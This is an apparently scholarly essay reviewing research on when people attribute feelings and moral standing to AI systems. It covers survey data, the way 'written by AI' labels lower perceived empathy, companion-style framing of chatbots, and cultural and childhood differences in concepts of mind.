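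The ability to recognise emotions was among the strongest features here. When Kang and colleagues asked South Korean readers how conscious Claude seemed, however, passages that showed an understanding of other people's feelings made little difference. The two studies differed in too many ways to compare directly, but we would expect this contrast if people sometimes want to protect a considerate machine without thinking that it feels more than other machines do.

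Conjoint results are relative. A participant who thought that no machine could be wronged still had to choose between two AIs, so she might have picked the one that cooperates without believing that either could be wronged. The averages also hide how features interact. Expressing emotions might matter a great deal in an AI with a face and hardly at all in one without a body, but the table would show only a value in between. The effect of intelligence looks small partly because every AI had at least some of it.

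The experiment also varied the cues participants saw, not what they attributed to the AI. Ladak and colleagues deliberately wrote "expresses emotions" instead of "feels emotions" because some people think an AI can't feel. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether participants inferred feeling from expression and then moral standing from feeling, or inferred moral standing directly from expression.

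### When harm or help comes first

Moral judgments can also influence how much feeling people attribute. In vignette experiments that Tanibe and colleagues describe, Ward, Olsen and Wegner found that people attributed more capacity for pain to a robot when someone harmed it than when someone treated it properly. They proposed that people expect a wrong to involve both someone who does it and someone who suffers it, so when people see what looks like cruelty with no obvious victim, they credit the robot with pain. The researchers called this dyadic completion.

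On this account, people make a moral judgement first and then attribute feeling. Tanibe and colleagues reasoned that good deeds should have the same effect, since help also seems to need someone who benefits. They asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's humanlike housework robot, HK-12, had broken down. In some versions, the participant either repaired the robot or only moved it to the next room. In others, the relative did one of these things while the participant watched.

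Participants who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it. They also gave it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away. Watching the relative repair it had no such effect. This rules out the explanation that a working robot seems more capable of pleasure than a broken one, because the relative's repairs would have fixed it just as well.

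The effect is narrow, however. It was clear for pleasure but was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged all the capacities for experience. Repairing the robot did not make people more reluctant to hit it with a bat. The participants were acquaintances of the researchers and their assistants, with only about 30 per version. Dyadic completion also doesn't explain why watching somebody else do a good deed made no difference, since that deed needs a beneficiary too. People may grow fond of things they have put work into, and that fondness could raise every rating at once.

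Tanibe and colleagues also report that attributed pleasure fully accounted, statistically, for the effect of helping on moral rights. Helping may have led people to see pleasure in the robot, which then led them to grant it rights. Or imagining the repair may have first made them feel protective, and they then rated the robot's pleasure to match. Participants gave both ratings after reading the same story, so the data would look much the same either way.

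A correlation between attributed feeling and moral standing has at least three possible explanations. People may protect something because they think it feels, or they may think it feels because they already believe somebody has treated it badly. A human-like face or long acquaintance might also increase both the feeling and the moral standing people attribute to it. The second explanation may work in reverse if meat-eaters deny minds to the animals they eat because they don't want to have wronged them. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app. They may have felt guilty because they believed it could suffer, or the guilt may have made its suffering more believable, or both.

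The Corion experiments are also vulnerable to this problem. In every version, participants read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Comparisons between the versions are still fair because the descriptions were randomly assigned. But participants might have attributed less feeling to Corion in every version if they hadn't read about this unfair treatment.

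### Agreeing, hesitating and paying

People can say in a survey that robots deserve protection without giving anything up, and their answer may not express concern for the robots. Lima and colleagues describe an argument for protecting social robots from cruelty so that people don't become crueller to each other. Someone who accepts this argument could support a ban on torturing robots while thinking that robots have no moral standing. A survey question measures attributed moral standing only if it asks whether the machine matters for its own sake.

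Hesitating to switch a robot off is harder to fake, and in an experiment that Ladak and colleagues cite, people hesitated longer over agreeable robots than disagreeable ones. But a delay of a few seconds has many possible causes. People may be reluctant to interrupt something pleasant, or unsure whether the experimenter means it. They may also know that they can switch the robot back on, in which case it isn't clear that they think they are harming it. Hesitation is better evidence of a moral judgement if it persists after people learn that nothing will be lost.

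Willingness to pay is a more demanding test. In economic exchanges that Lima and colleagues mention, people offered more money to systems that expressed emotions. Whether this was kindness depends on the rules. If the machine can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing, a player may offer more to one that seems easily offended just to protect her own share.

PRISM's *Lucius Caviola*, a profile of a researcher who studies attitudes to digital minds, reports the more surprising result that people refused to "harm" AI in economic games even when they explicitly believed that it wasn't conscious. If the finding holds up, people can act as if they were morally concerned about AI without attributing feelings to it, which makes such behaviour harder to use as evidence that they think AI can suffer. The players may have been following a rule about not hurting others, or protecting their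 image of themselves as decent people. They may also have been hedging, since someone who puts the chance of consciousness at 2 per cent will say that she doesn't believe in it, yet might give up a few pence to avoid the risk.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying how much people must pay to avoid harming the AI. Both habit and hedging should weaken as the price rises, but only hedging should depend on how likely people think it is that the AI can feel. Paying to protect the AI when nobody will find out would also be better evidence of concern for it than paying in front of an experimenter.

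### American opinion

The Sentience Institute has tracked US opinion since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives the figures for late 2024. In a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults, 17 per cent believed that sentient AI already exists, 45 per cent believed that it doesn't and 38 per cent were unsure. Sixty-six per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), so newer figures should follow.

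Earlier waves are now mainly of historical interest, but they asked more about rights. In 2023, according to Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), 71 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 38 per cent supported legal rights for them. This gap illustrates how agreement shrinks as the commitment becomes more definite. The same paper reports 69 per cent support for a ban on sentient AI that year, while the later report gives 62 per cent for 2023 and 58 per cent for 2021. The institute ran two surveys in 2023, which probably explains the difference between the two 2023 figures. That difference makes small changes from year to year hard to interpret.

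Support for a ban shouldn't be counted as moral concern. A person could want a ban to prevent machines from suffering, or because she fears them. The 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute suggests that fear is more common, since people who favoured caution about AI tended to show less concern for its treatment.

The 2024 survey also raises some doubt about how far the experiments generalise. Alongside the representative sample, the researchers surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, the online platform that supplied participants for both the conjoint study and the Corion experiments. The Prolific group knew more about AI but showed less moral concern for it, and only 11 per cent thought sentient AI exists. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not explain the gap. Describing an AI as sentient might still have the same effect in both groups, but the average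 ratings from such experiments are not a reliable measure of Americans' views.

### Sentient and still excluded

Some people who accept that an AI is sentient may still deny it moral standing because of what it is made of. *Substratism* names this bias by analogy with racism and speciesism, and presents an eight-item scale for measuring it, based on five studies with 2,129 participants. It reports that people grant AIs little moral concern, even when the AIs are described as indistinguishable from humans. Participants who scored higher on the scale were more likely to put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and in decisions about charity. The scores also predicted who chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition.

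The scores were only weakly related to other prejudices, or not related at all, so they don't just reflect general hostility to outsiders. But someone can put humans first and still grant AIs some standing, just as a parent who rescues her own child before a stranger's can think the stranger's child also has a claim to rescue. A participant may also imagine an AI that is "indistinguishable from humans" but feels nothing, and her lack of concern would then follow from the simple account instead of refuting it.

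Telling people that an AI is sentient doesn't make all of them believe it. After reading that Corion had a wide range of moods and emotions, participants in the experiment by Pauketat and colleagues rated its sentience at 69 out of 100 on average. Many of them evidently doubted what they had read, or took it to describe something less than human feeling. Researchers looking for people who believe an AI is sentient but would deny it moral standing would have to ask participants how fully they accept that it is sentient, then look at those who accept it completely.

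Legal experts have come closer to answering on those terms. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of 500 law professors across the English-speaking world, of whom just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for granting standing to sentient AI, assuming such AI exists. But legal standing is roughly the right to have one's case heard in court, so a professor could say that existing law offers no basis for it and still think that torturing a sentient machine would be deeply wrong.

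In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, most respondents agreed that if a large language model developed the capacity to suffer, we should protect its welfare. This item expresses the simple account, and the result suggests that only a minority reject that account outright. But a respondent who is sure that no language model will ever be able to suffer can agree without committing herself to protecting any.

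## What changes when people are told a machine wrote it

The woman has known all along that she was writing to a chatbot. Suppose instead that she had posted about her sister on a support forum, and an account with no name or picture had replied, "I am worried about you." She would probably have assumed that someone was worried about her. If she then noticed the words "generated by AI" in small print underneath, she might feel a little foolish for having taken comfort in the reply, even though its wording hadn't changed.

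People and language models write differently, so comparing AI replies labelled as AI with human replies labelled as human can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Some experiments keep the text the same and vary only the label, as Gibbs, Kushner and Mills did with their poets and random program. A crossed design varies the author as well. Researchers collect replies from people and from a model, then give half of each a true label and half a false one. They measure the effect of the label by comparing replies labelled as AI with replies labelled as human, averaged over who wrote them, and the effect of the author by comparing the model's replies with people's, averaged over the labels.

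*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) illustrates why the false labels are useful. Participants read about somebody's good or bad experience and compared two replies, one from a person and one from GPT-4. Without labels, they rated the AI's replies as more compassionate by 0.65 points on a 5-point scale in one experiment and by 0.83 points in another, where the human writers were volunteers at a crisis helpline. Truthful labels cut these gaps by more than half, to 0.27 and 0.38, but people may have thought less of the AI's replies, more of the human ones, or both.

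### Two ways a label can work

The odds calculation used for understanding also works for feeling. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader who doesn't know what sent a reply thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the source feels anything for her, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then reads "I am worried about you", and thinks a source that feels something for her is three times as likely to write this as one that doesn't. Her odds rise to 3 to 9, which is a 25 per cent chance.

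An AI label could lower her starting estimate, say from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. The same words would still treble the odds, bringing her to about 12 per cent. Alternatively, the label could make the words weaker evidence without changing her starting estimate. A program trained on human writing will produce sympathetic sentences whether or not it feels anything, so she might think the sentence only 1.2 times as likely to come from a source that feels as from one that doesn't. Her odds would then be 1.2 to 9, which is also about 12 per cent.

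| | Before "I am worried about you" | After it |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 10% | 25% |
| Label lowers the starting point | 4% | 12% |
| Label makes the words weaker evidence | 10% | 12% |

Telling people that a machine wrote a reply could lower their initial estimate that the writer has feelings, or it could make the words weaker evidence of feelings. To tell these effects apart, a researcher has to vary the words as well as the label, by comparing a reply that expresses worry with one that doesn't. Expressing worry still raises the estimate considerably if the label lowers the starting point, but hardly at all if the label makes the words weaker evidence. In both cases it adds fewer percentage points than it does without a label, so a smaller increase doesn't show which effect the label has. A label may also have both effects at once, and answers on a 5-point scale are not probabilities,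 so experiments can give only a rough idea of which matters more.

### Feeling heard

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an early experiment with the crossed design. Participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from either Bing Chat or another person, with a label that named the writer truly or falsely. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human.

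In USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, an article from the researchers' business school, Wakslak says the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out. An AI reply labelled as AI therefore did about as well as a human reply labelled as human. However, the human writers had no training in giving support and tended to offer more practical suggestions, which may be less welcome when someone is upset. The label had less effect on people with a more positive view of AI.

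Feeling heard includes feeling validated and valued as well as understood. A lower score could mean that participants thought the AI hadn't understood their problem, or that they thought it had understood but didn't care.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional experience and read a reply that they believed came from either an AI or a person. A language model wrote all the replies, so the studies test the effect of the label and can't compare human with AI writing. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

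In some of the studies, researchers prompted the model to stress one part of empathy: understanding the person's emotions, sharing them, or caring about the person's wellbeing. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that stressed understanding got almost the same ratings whether they were labeled as written by a person or by an AI. Replies that stressed shared feeling or care seemed more empathic when participants believed a person had written them.

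This resembles the gap between intelligence and experience in ratings of ChatGPT. People will believe that a program has understood them, so the label does little to lower their ratings of a reply that expresses only understanding. The result also slightly favours the idea that labels make expressions of feeling weaker evidence. If the label mainly lowered the starting point, it should have reduced the ratings of all the replies somewhat, at least if people consider whether the source feels anything when they judge how empathic it is.

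Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the studies as a class project, with 272 people and a newer model. The label effect was, if anything, larger, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. But empathy ratings were very high under both labels, averaging 8.5 out of 10 for the supposed AI and 9.2 for the supposed human in Zhao's main test.

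Zhao also found significant label effects for shared feeling and care but not for understanding. This fits the later studies by Rubin and colleagues, but a significant result for one question and a non-significant one for another don't show that the effects differ in size.

### Distrust that has little to do with feeling

Labels can also lower ratings of qualities that don't require feeling, such as reliability. In the first study in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 1,050 participants rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with an AI. They rated advice labelled as AI less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) than advice labelled as human. The label did not affect how comprehensible they found the advice.

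Advice labeled as coming from a human and an AI together received about the same ratings for empathy and reliability as advice labeled as coming from the AI alone. Reliability ratings dropped as much as empathy ratings, which suggests that people distrusted any medical advice involving an AI and marked it down on everything except clarity. A more complicated explanation is that the label weakened the sympathetic phrases. People would hardly deny that the human in the pair can feel concern for a patient, but they might doubt that the human chose those phrases.

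PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports a study in which people rated human therapy transcripts above AI ones for empathy, factual correctness and professionalism once they learned who had written each.

This distrust isn't universal. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages*, policy messages moved readers' support by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and labeling them as the work of an AI or a human expert, or leaving them unlabeled, made no significant difference. Readers may feel able to judge a political argument for themselves, whereas most patients have to take an adviser's word that a drug is safe. The woman on the forum is in a similar position to those patients, because she can't check whether anyone is worried about her.

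### Advice about a break-up

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that labels matter a great deal. The study used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, 50 written by people and 50 by GPT-4. Each participant rated five of them, all under the same label. In the first experiment, with 641 people in the analysis, participants were told that a human wrote the advice, that an AI wrote it, or nothing about the author. The second, with 500, used only the human and AI labels.

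Participants answered one question, on a scale from 1 to 5, about each part of empathy. They rated whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state (understanding), to "experience similar emotions or situations" (shared feeling), and to be motivated to engage empathetically (care). They also rated how satisfied they would be with the advice, as a measure of overall quality.

In the second experiment, advice that GPT-4 actually wrote scored higher than human-written advice for understanding (an average of 4.17 compared with 3.50), care (4.28 compared with 3.93) and quality. There was no significant difference in shared feeling. The first experiment had the same pattern.

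The labels mattered less and had no significant effects in the first experiment. In the second, the AI label significantly lowered shared feeling, from 3.41 to 3.08, and overall quality, from 3.91 to 3.60. Festor and colleagues conclude that perceptions of understanding and care depended on the text and were unaffected by who people thought had written it.

That conclusion goes further than their data. They corrected for testing several outcomes and then required a p-value below .01 instead of the usual .05. In the second experiment, the p-value for the label's effect was .012 for care and .04 for understanding, so both missed the strict threshold but would have met the usual one. A strict threshold reduces false positives, but missing it is not evidence that the label had no effect. In the first experiment, average ratings were lowest under the AI label on all four questions for both kinds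 of author, though these eight results came from the same raters and so aren't independent confirmations.

Using one question for each part of empathy also makes a small effect harder to detect, because there are no other answers to average with a careless or idiosyncratic one. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this and note that Rubin and colleagues used several questions for each part.

One published figure is probably a mistake. Festor and colleagues report that the actual author's effect on care in the second experiment was d = 0.68, which would be twice the effect in the first, but the averages and standard deviations they report for care give about 0.38. The figure of 0.68 and its confidence interval are identical to those for understanding, so someone may have copied them from there. The actual author still affected care, but only modestly.

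The question about shared feeling has a different problem, because it asked about similar emotions "or situations". A participant could give the supposed AI a low score just because GPT-4 has never had a partner who moved abroad, without considering whether it can feel. The label had its clearest effect on empathy on this question, so it would be useful to know how much of that effect would remain if researchers asked only about emotions.

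Even allowing for all this, the label effects on understanding and care look small. The participants' role may partly explain this. Yin and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues asked people to judge replies to their own troubles, while Festor and colleagues asked them to judge advice to someone else. An onlooker can rate how caring a reply sounds, as she might rate a character in a novel, but the recipient also wants to know whether somebody cares about her.

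But Ovsyannikova and colleagues also used onlookers, and their labels made a considerable difference. People in their experiments compared an AI reply with a human one side by side, which may have drawn attention to the labels. Festor and colleagues also chose texts that an earlier group of readers had found especially human. An AI label may do less harm to such texts because they don't match most people's less flattering idea of AI writing.

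### Care and intention

The wish to improve someone's wellbeing, which researchers call motivational empathy, is only one of the intentions that people might attribute to a source. If the woman decided that the chatbot expressed worry to keep her on the app, she would be attributing a lot of intention to it but no care. She might even see more intention in the reply after learning that an AI wrote it, if she assumes that the company designed every sentence to hold her attention.

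The ratings of care therefore don't show whether a label changes how likely people are to think that a source chose its words for a purpose. Researchers could find out by asking separately whether the source was trying to achieve something and whether it wanted the reader to be well for her own sake. They could also vary the supposed purpose. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a commentary on AI empathy, mentions a study in which researchers led people to believe that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none in particular. If people rated a supposedly manipulative AI low for care but as high as the caring one for acting on purpose, the two judgements would clearly be distinct.

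### Choosing a person anyway

People don't always choose the source whose replies they rate most highly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding he had died in his sleep. For each situation, participants chose whether to get a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were always true.

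In the first three studies, participants chose the human deck 57, 58 and 62 per cent of the time. Yet in the first study they rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher than the human replies on a 7-point scale of qualities such as empathy and comfort. The second study found similar gaps. In the third, where the human replies came from people selected or trained for their empathy, the AI's lead was only about 0.2 points. In a fourth study, participants asked for replies to their own experiences.

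Participants even thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, although they knew it was an AI. They might have meant only that the replies looked like they would take a person a lot of effort. If they meant it literally, telling them that a machine wrote the replies didn't stop them from believing it had tried hard.

There are ordinary explanations for the combination of choices and ratings that Wenger and colleagues call a paradox. People made each choice before seeing the reply, so they may have expected the human one to be better, although in the first three studies they read a reply after every choice and could have learned otherwise. They also rated AI replies only when they had asked for one, and they may have been in the mood for it then. The preference for human replies was also mild, at 57 per cent. Someone who alternated between the decks out of curiosity but picked the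 human one slightly more often would produce about the same figure.

The choices might also reflect something that the ratings don't measure. When Rubin and colleagues offered participants a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human, many chose to wait. They expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. Some even chose to have a person read about their experience and send no reply, so the quality of the writing can't explain their choice. They seem to have wanted somebody to know what had happened to them, and to have doubted that an AI could know it in the same way.

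### When low expectations help

Believing that an AI can't feel much may also make it easier to accept its help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of support after minor upsets, such as a rude remark, with 3,341 employed US adults. Some participants imagined the exchange, and others had a real one with an AI or a person.

In the first three studies, people who received support from an AI were less afraid that the source would think badly of them, and this was associated with better wellbeing afterwards. The woman might tell a chatbot that she is tired of her sister's illness, something she would never tell a friend. Raveendhran and Foulk argue that people expect an AI to have little capacity for emotion, and therefore little motive to judge them.

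The other three studies were about expectations of empathy. People expected less empathy from an AI, so its replies more often exceeded their expectations, and they then considered its support more effective. This is compatible with the finding that an AI label lowers ratings of empathy, because a reply can exceed expectations and still seem less empathic than a person's. For example, if someone expects a chatbot to score 2 out of 10 and gives it 5, it has exceeded their expectations but still scored lower than a friend who was expected to score 8 and did.

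Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the benefits come from thinking that an AI can't feel or from thinking that it has no motive to judge. The difference would matter to someone who believes that a chatbot has no feelings but that the company behind it is reading her messages, because she might still worry about what the company would do with them.

The benefit of surprise may not last, either, because someone who has found a chatbot's replies warm a hundred times should expect the next one to be warm. The studies measured outcomes immediately after a single exchange, and Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that the effects might change as people get used to AI support.

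### Closeness and conversation

A label can also change how much people put into a conversation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German university students took turns with a partner answering increasingly personal questions for 15 minutes. The students did not know that their partner's answers had been prepared in advance, either by other students or by a language model playing fictional students. One of the studies, which analysed 334 people, paired each type of author with each label, human or AI, and everyone in it answered the more personal questions.

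When students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to AI partners than to human ones, apparently because the AI's answers disclosed more. They felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI and wrote shorter answers, but they still came to feel somewhat closer to it during the exchange.

Shorter messages would give a real chatbot less to respond to, so its replies might become more generic and seem to confirm that it didn't care. The prepared answers in this experiment prevented that, so the results may underestimate how much a label affects a real conversation. On the other hand, the supposed AI said it was 25 and described what it was studying at university. Students who knew this couldn't be true may have found it harder to warm to this AI than to one that spoke openly as an AI.

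### Text without a label

Much of what people read has no label, so they either guess who wrote it or don't think about it. A reader who thinks a message is equally likely to be from a person or an AI should rate it about halfway between the ratings she would give if she knew. If she would rate its warmth 80 knowing a person wrote it and 60 knowing an AI did, she should rate it about 70.

Readers don't seem to allow enough for the possibility that AI wrote a message. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) studied people's impressions of someone who sent them a message. Their impressions were much worse when they knew the sender had used AI to generate it. When nobody mentioned AI, their impressions were almost the same as for messages the sender had written alone. Even people who were told that the sender might have used AI judged the sender more favourably than that possibility warranted. These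 judgements were about a human sender, who may seem lazy or insincere for using AI, so they don't show what readers would attribute to an AI that wrote to them directly.

In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, texts without a label received nearly the same ratings as texts labelled human, whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. Participants may have assumed that the author was human, or may have judged the words without thinking about the author. The choice of texts also encouraged the assumption of a human author. On a scale from 1 (definitely AI-generated) to 5 (definitely human-written), earlier readers had given GPT-4's 50 pieces an average of 4.40, compared with 4.87 for the 50 human ones. The GPT-4 pieces were the most convincing from a larger collection, so the scores show that readers can confidently mistake AI text for human writing, but not how often they do.

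In the Turing test, judges talk to an unseen partner and decide whether it is human. When a program passes, judges assume about it whatever they assume about people, including that it has feelings. But deciding that a partner is human is different from attributing a mind to it. Jones and Bergen found that some judges mistook ELIZA for a person because it seemed too bad to be a modern AI. And someone who correctly identifies a chatbot can still believe that it cares about her.

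Suspecting that an AI helped write a reply can have some of the same effect as being told so. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, the more participants believed that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they found it, though nobody had suggested this to them. The influence may run the other way, because a reply that seems cold or formulaic is more likely to make a reader suspect AI. To settle this, researchers would have to create the suspicion themselves and keep the reply the same.

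Zhao reports that this finding did not replicate, but the test was whether suspicion of outside help mattered more under the human label than under the AI label. For the human label alone, the published coefficients imply that empathy ratings fell by about 0.3 points out of 10 for each standard deviation increase in suspicion. The standard error works out at about 0.15, so the fall would be significant by the usual standard. The replication therefore gives the original finding some support, although Zhao presents the analysis as exploratory.

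Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* quotes Perry, a researcher on the original studies, warning that messages may stop seeming sincere as people come to assume that AI wrote them all. If so, someone who really is worried about the woman would also find it harder to convince her. The readers in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* had not become that suspicious, and gave senders the benefit of the doubt even after a hint.

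### Reminders

A chatbot could keep reminding its users that it is an AI. A second reminder gives a user no new information, so it shouldn't change her beliefs. If repetition works, it must be by bringing to mind something she knows but isn't thinking about when she reads "I am worried about you".

The two experiments by Festor and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on whether repeating the label strengthens its effect. Participants saw the label three times in the first experiment. In the second, they saw it on every page, next to a picture of a robot or a person. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered ratings of shared feeling by about 0.13 points in the first experiment and 0.33 in the second. It lowered ratings of overall quality by about 0.17 and 0.31 points. Repetition may have roughly doubled the effect, but the second experiment also had clearer instructions, and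 fewer of its participants failed the check on what they remembered about the label. Excluding people who fail such a check can also cause problems.

A page heading in a survey also differs from a reminder in the middle of a conversation. A direct test would assign people to the same chatbot with no reminder, one at the start, or one every few messages, then ask what they think the chatbot understands, intends and feels. The test should also record how long they keep talking and how much they tell the chatbot. A reminder could make the woman feel less cared for and, if Raveendhran and Foulk are right, more willing to talk.

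Festor and colleagues did not ask about moral standing, and empathy ratings are a poor substitute because people might rate an AI's reply as very caring and still see nothing wrong with insulting the AI. A label could also lower the moral standing people grant an author without changing how much feeling they attribute to it, since some people put humans and animals ahead of AIs even when they read that the AIs are indistinguishable from humans. Researchers could test this by adding a question to the crossed design about whether it would be wrong to send the author a cruel answer, then checking whether the label changes responses among people who gave the author the same rating for feeling.

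## What people learn from culture, childhood and use

Before the woman read the chatbot's reply, she had learned from the people around her an idea of what worry is and what other capacities go with it. She also had beliefs about chatbots, perhaps from an advertisement for a companion app or an article about word prediction. If she has typed to this one every night for months, she may answer it out of habit, as she would a friend. People can learn any of these without the others. A child who has never seen a computer knows what worry is, and an engineer who knows how a language model works may still thank it.

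If people in two countries rate a chatbot's feelings differently, they may have different concepts of feeling, different beliefs about chatbots, or different amounts of experience with them. The ratings alone are not enough to determine which.

### Concepts of mind in five cultures

Weisman, who had used beetles and robots to study how Americans group mental capacities, later worked with a team of anthropologists and psychologists on a study that used a similar method. They questioned 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. According to UMass Amherst, where one of the anthropologists works, the team asked about things as different as a rock, a mobile phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost. They then looked for capacities that people tended to attribute together.

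In all five places, both adults and children grouped cognitive abilities such as memory separately from bodily sensations such as hunger and pain. The grouping of emotions varied more. Sloat reports in *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions* that adults in the United States, Thailand and China treated social and emotional abilities as a third group. In Ghana, love and pride went more with the mind, while in Vanuatu, pride went with bodily sensations and happiness with cognitive abilities. The Thai and Chinese adults resembled the Americans, so the differences don't follow an East-West divide.

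Children were most like the adults around them in separating mind from body, and least like them in how they understood emotions. The researchers concluded that children may be predisposed to separate mind from body but have to learn the social and moral value of different parts of mental life. The predisposition is less certain than the learning, because six-year-olds everywhere have spent years being hungry, forgetting things and hearing adults talk about both, and could have learned the distinction that way.

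The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow* describes another study, in which people in six countries agreed that perceptual abilities develop early in life and reflective ones later. Meng, one of the researchers, cautions that results from six countries can't show that the view is universal.

People can share the same concepts of mental life and still disagree about a particular machine. Factor analysis, which is used to study the structure of those concepts, is based on correlations between ratings. If everyone in one town rated every capacity of a phone two points higher than people in the next town did, the correlations within each town would be identical. The analysis would therefore produce the same structure for both towns, despite their different opinions of the phone.

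Differences in how people group mental capacities could matter more for whether they move from one attribution to another. Someone who groups love with thinking, as the Ghanaian adults tended to, might take signs that a chatbot thinks as signs that it could love. Someone who groups emotions separately could believe that the chatbot thinks without believing that it could love. To test this, researchers would have to measure how people group these capacities and then ask the same people about a chatbot.

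### Machine, tool or companion

Beliefs about what chatbots are can change in a few minutes. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults without expertise in computing to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines that predict the next word, another as tools for jobs such as summarising text, and the third as companions. The companion video compared talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". All three videos had the same narrator and shared much of their content.

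Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The researchers used factor analysis to sort these into three groups.

| Capacities | After the companion video | In the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including having intentions and being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
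| Physiological, such as getting hungry | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each but did not change physiological ratings. The machine and tool videos did not reliably change any of the three. Because the researchers assigned the videos at random, this is direct evidence that portrayal can change what people attribute to language models.

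It is less clear that the video made people think the models have feelings, because the "emotional" group also includes free will, thoughts, intentions and beliefs. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and a shorter list, where the only "emotional" capacities were those four and self-awareness. The companion video again raised ratings, but this replication is better evidence about intention than about feeling.

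The choice of groups also explains an apparent contradiction. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier analysis of the same 470 people, sorted the capacities into the body, heart and mind groups from Weisman's US studies and found that ratings rose in all three. But its body group included "having intentions" and "being conscious" as well as "getting hungry", so ratings for the group could rise without anyone becoming more likely to believe that a language model gets hungry.

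Participants may also have repeated what they had just heard in the video. The researchers judged that it mentioned five of the 40 capacities, such as understanding how others feel. Ratings of those five were about 1 point higher after the companion video than with no video. Ratings of the other 35 were also about 0.4 points higher, so the effect went beyond the capacities the researchers counted as mentioned. But they counted strictly. They included "feeling love" in the other 35, although the video's description of a friend who truly cares about you comes close to it.

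The machine video also comes close to testing whether people attribute less feeling to a chatbot once they know how it works. It explained next-word prediction, and ratings were no lower than with no video. Emotional ratings could hardly have fallen because they were already near the bottom of the scale, but cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. Learning that a model predicts words evidently doesn't persuade many people that it can't reason or remember.

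The participants may have been unusually open to persuasion, since 47 per cent had used ChatGPT only a few times and most had never used the other chatbots the researchers listed. They also gave their ratings soon after seeing a single message, whereas most people hear several that conflict. Anthis and colleagues analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, interviewed AI professionals, and found descriptions of AI that ranged from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind". We don't know whether the effect of seeing one description for five minutes would last through a week of hearing the others.

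A machine's advertised role may have a similar effect. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people attributed more emotional capacities, but not more cognitive ones, to social robots than to robots with an economic role. If a company sold the same program as both a companion and an office assistant, people might therefore attribute more feelings to the companion.

### What children think of Alexa

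Young children have less experience than adults with both people and machines. Chen and colleagues cite findings that children may attribute mental lives to toys they are attached to or use in pretend play. They suggest that people typically correct this as they learn their culture's view of what has a mind.

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, asked 127 US children aged 4 to 11 about the voice assistant Alexa, the robot vacuum Roomba and the small humanoid robot Nao. Their answers formed three clusters: having experiences, having a mind and deserving moral treatment. The children attributed some of these features to each machine, but older children attributed fewer. Older and younger children also differed in whether they thought a machine was free to act otherwise in a moral situation.

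One ten-year-old in the study objected to yelling at the technology because the noise might break its microphone, and another because the robot would feel sad. Only the second child's reason concerned the machine for its own sake.

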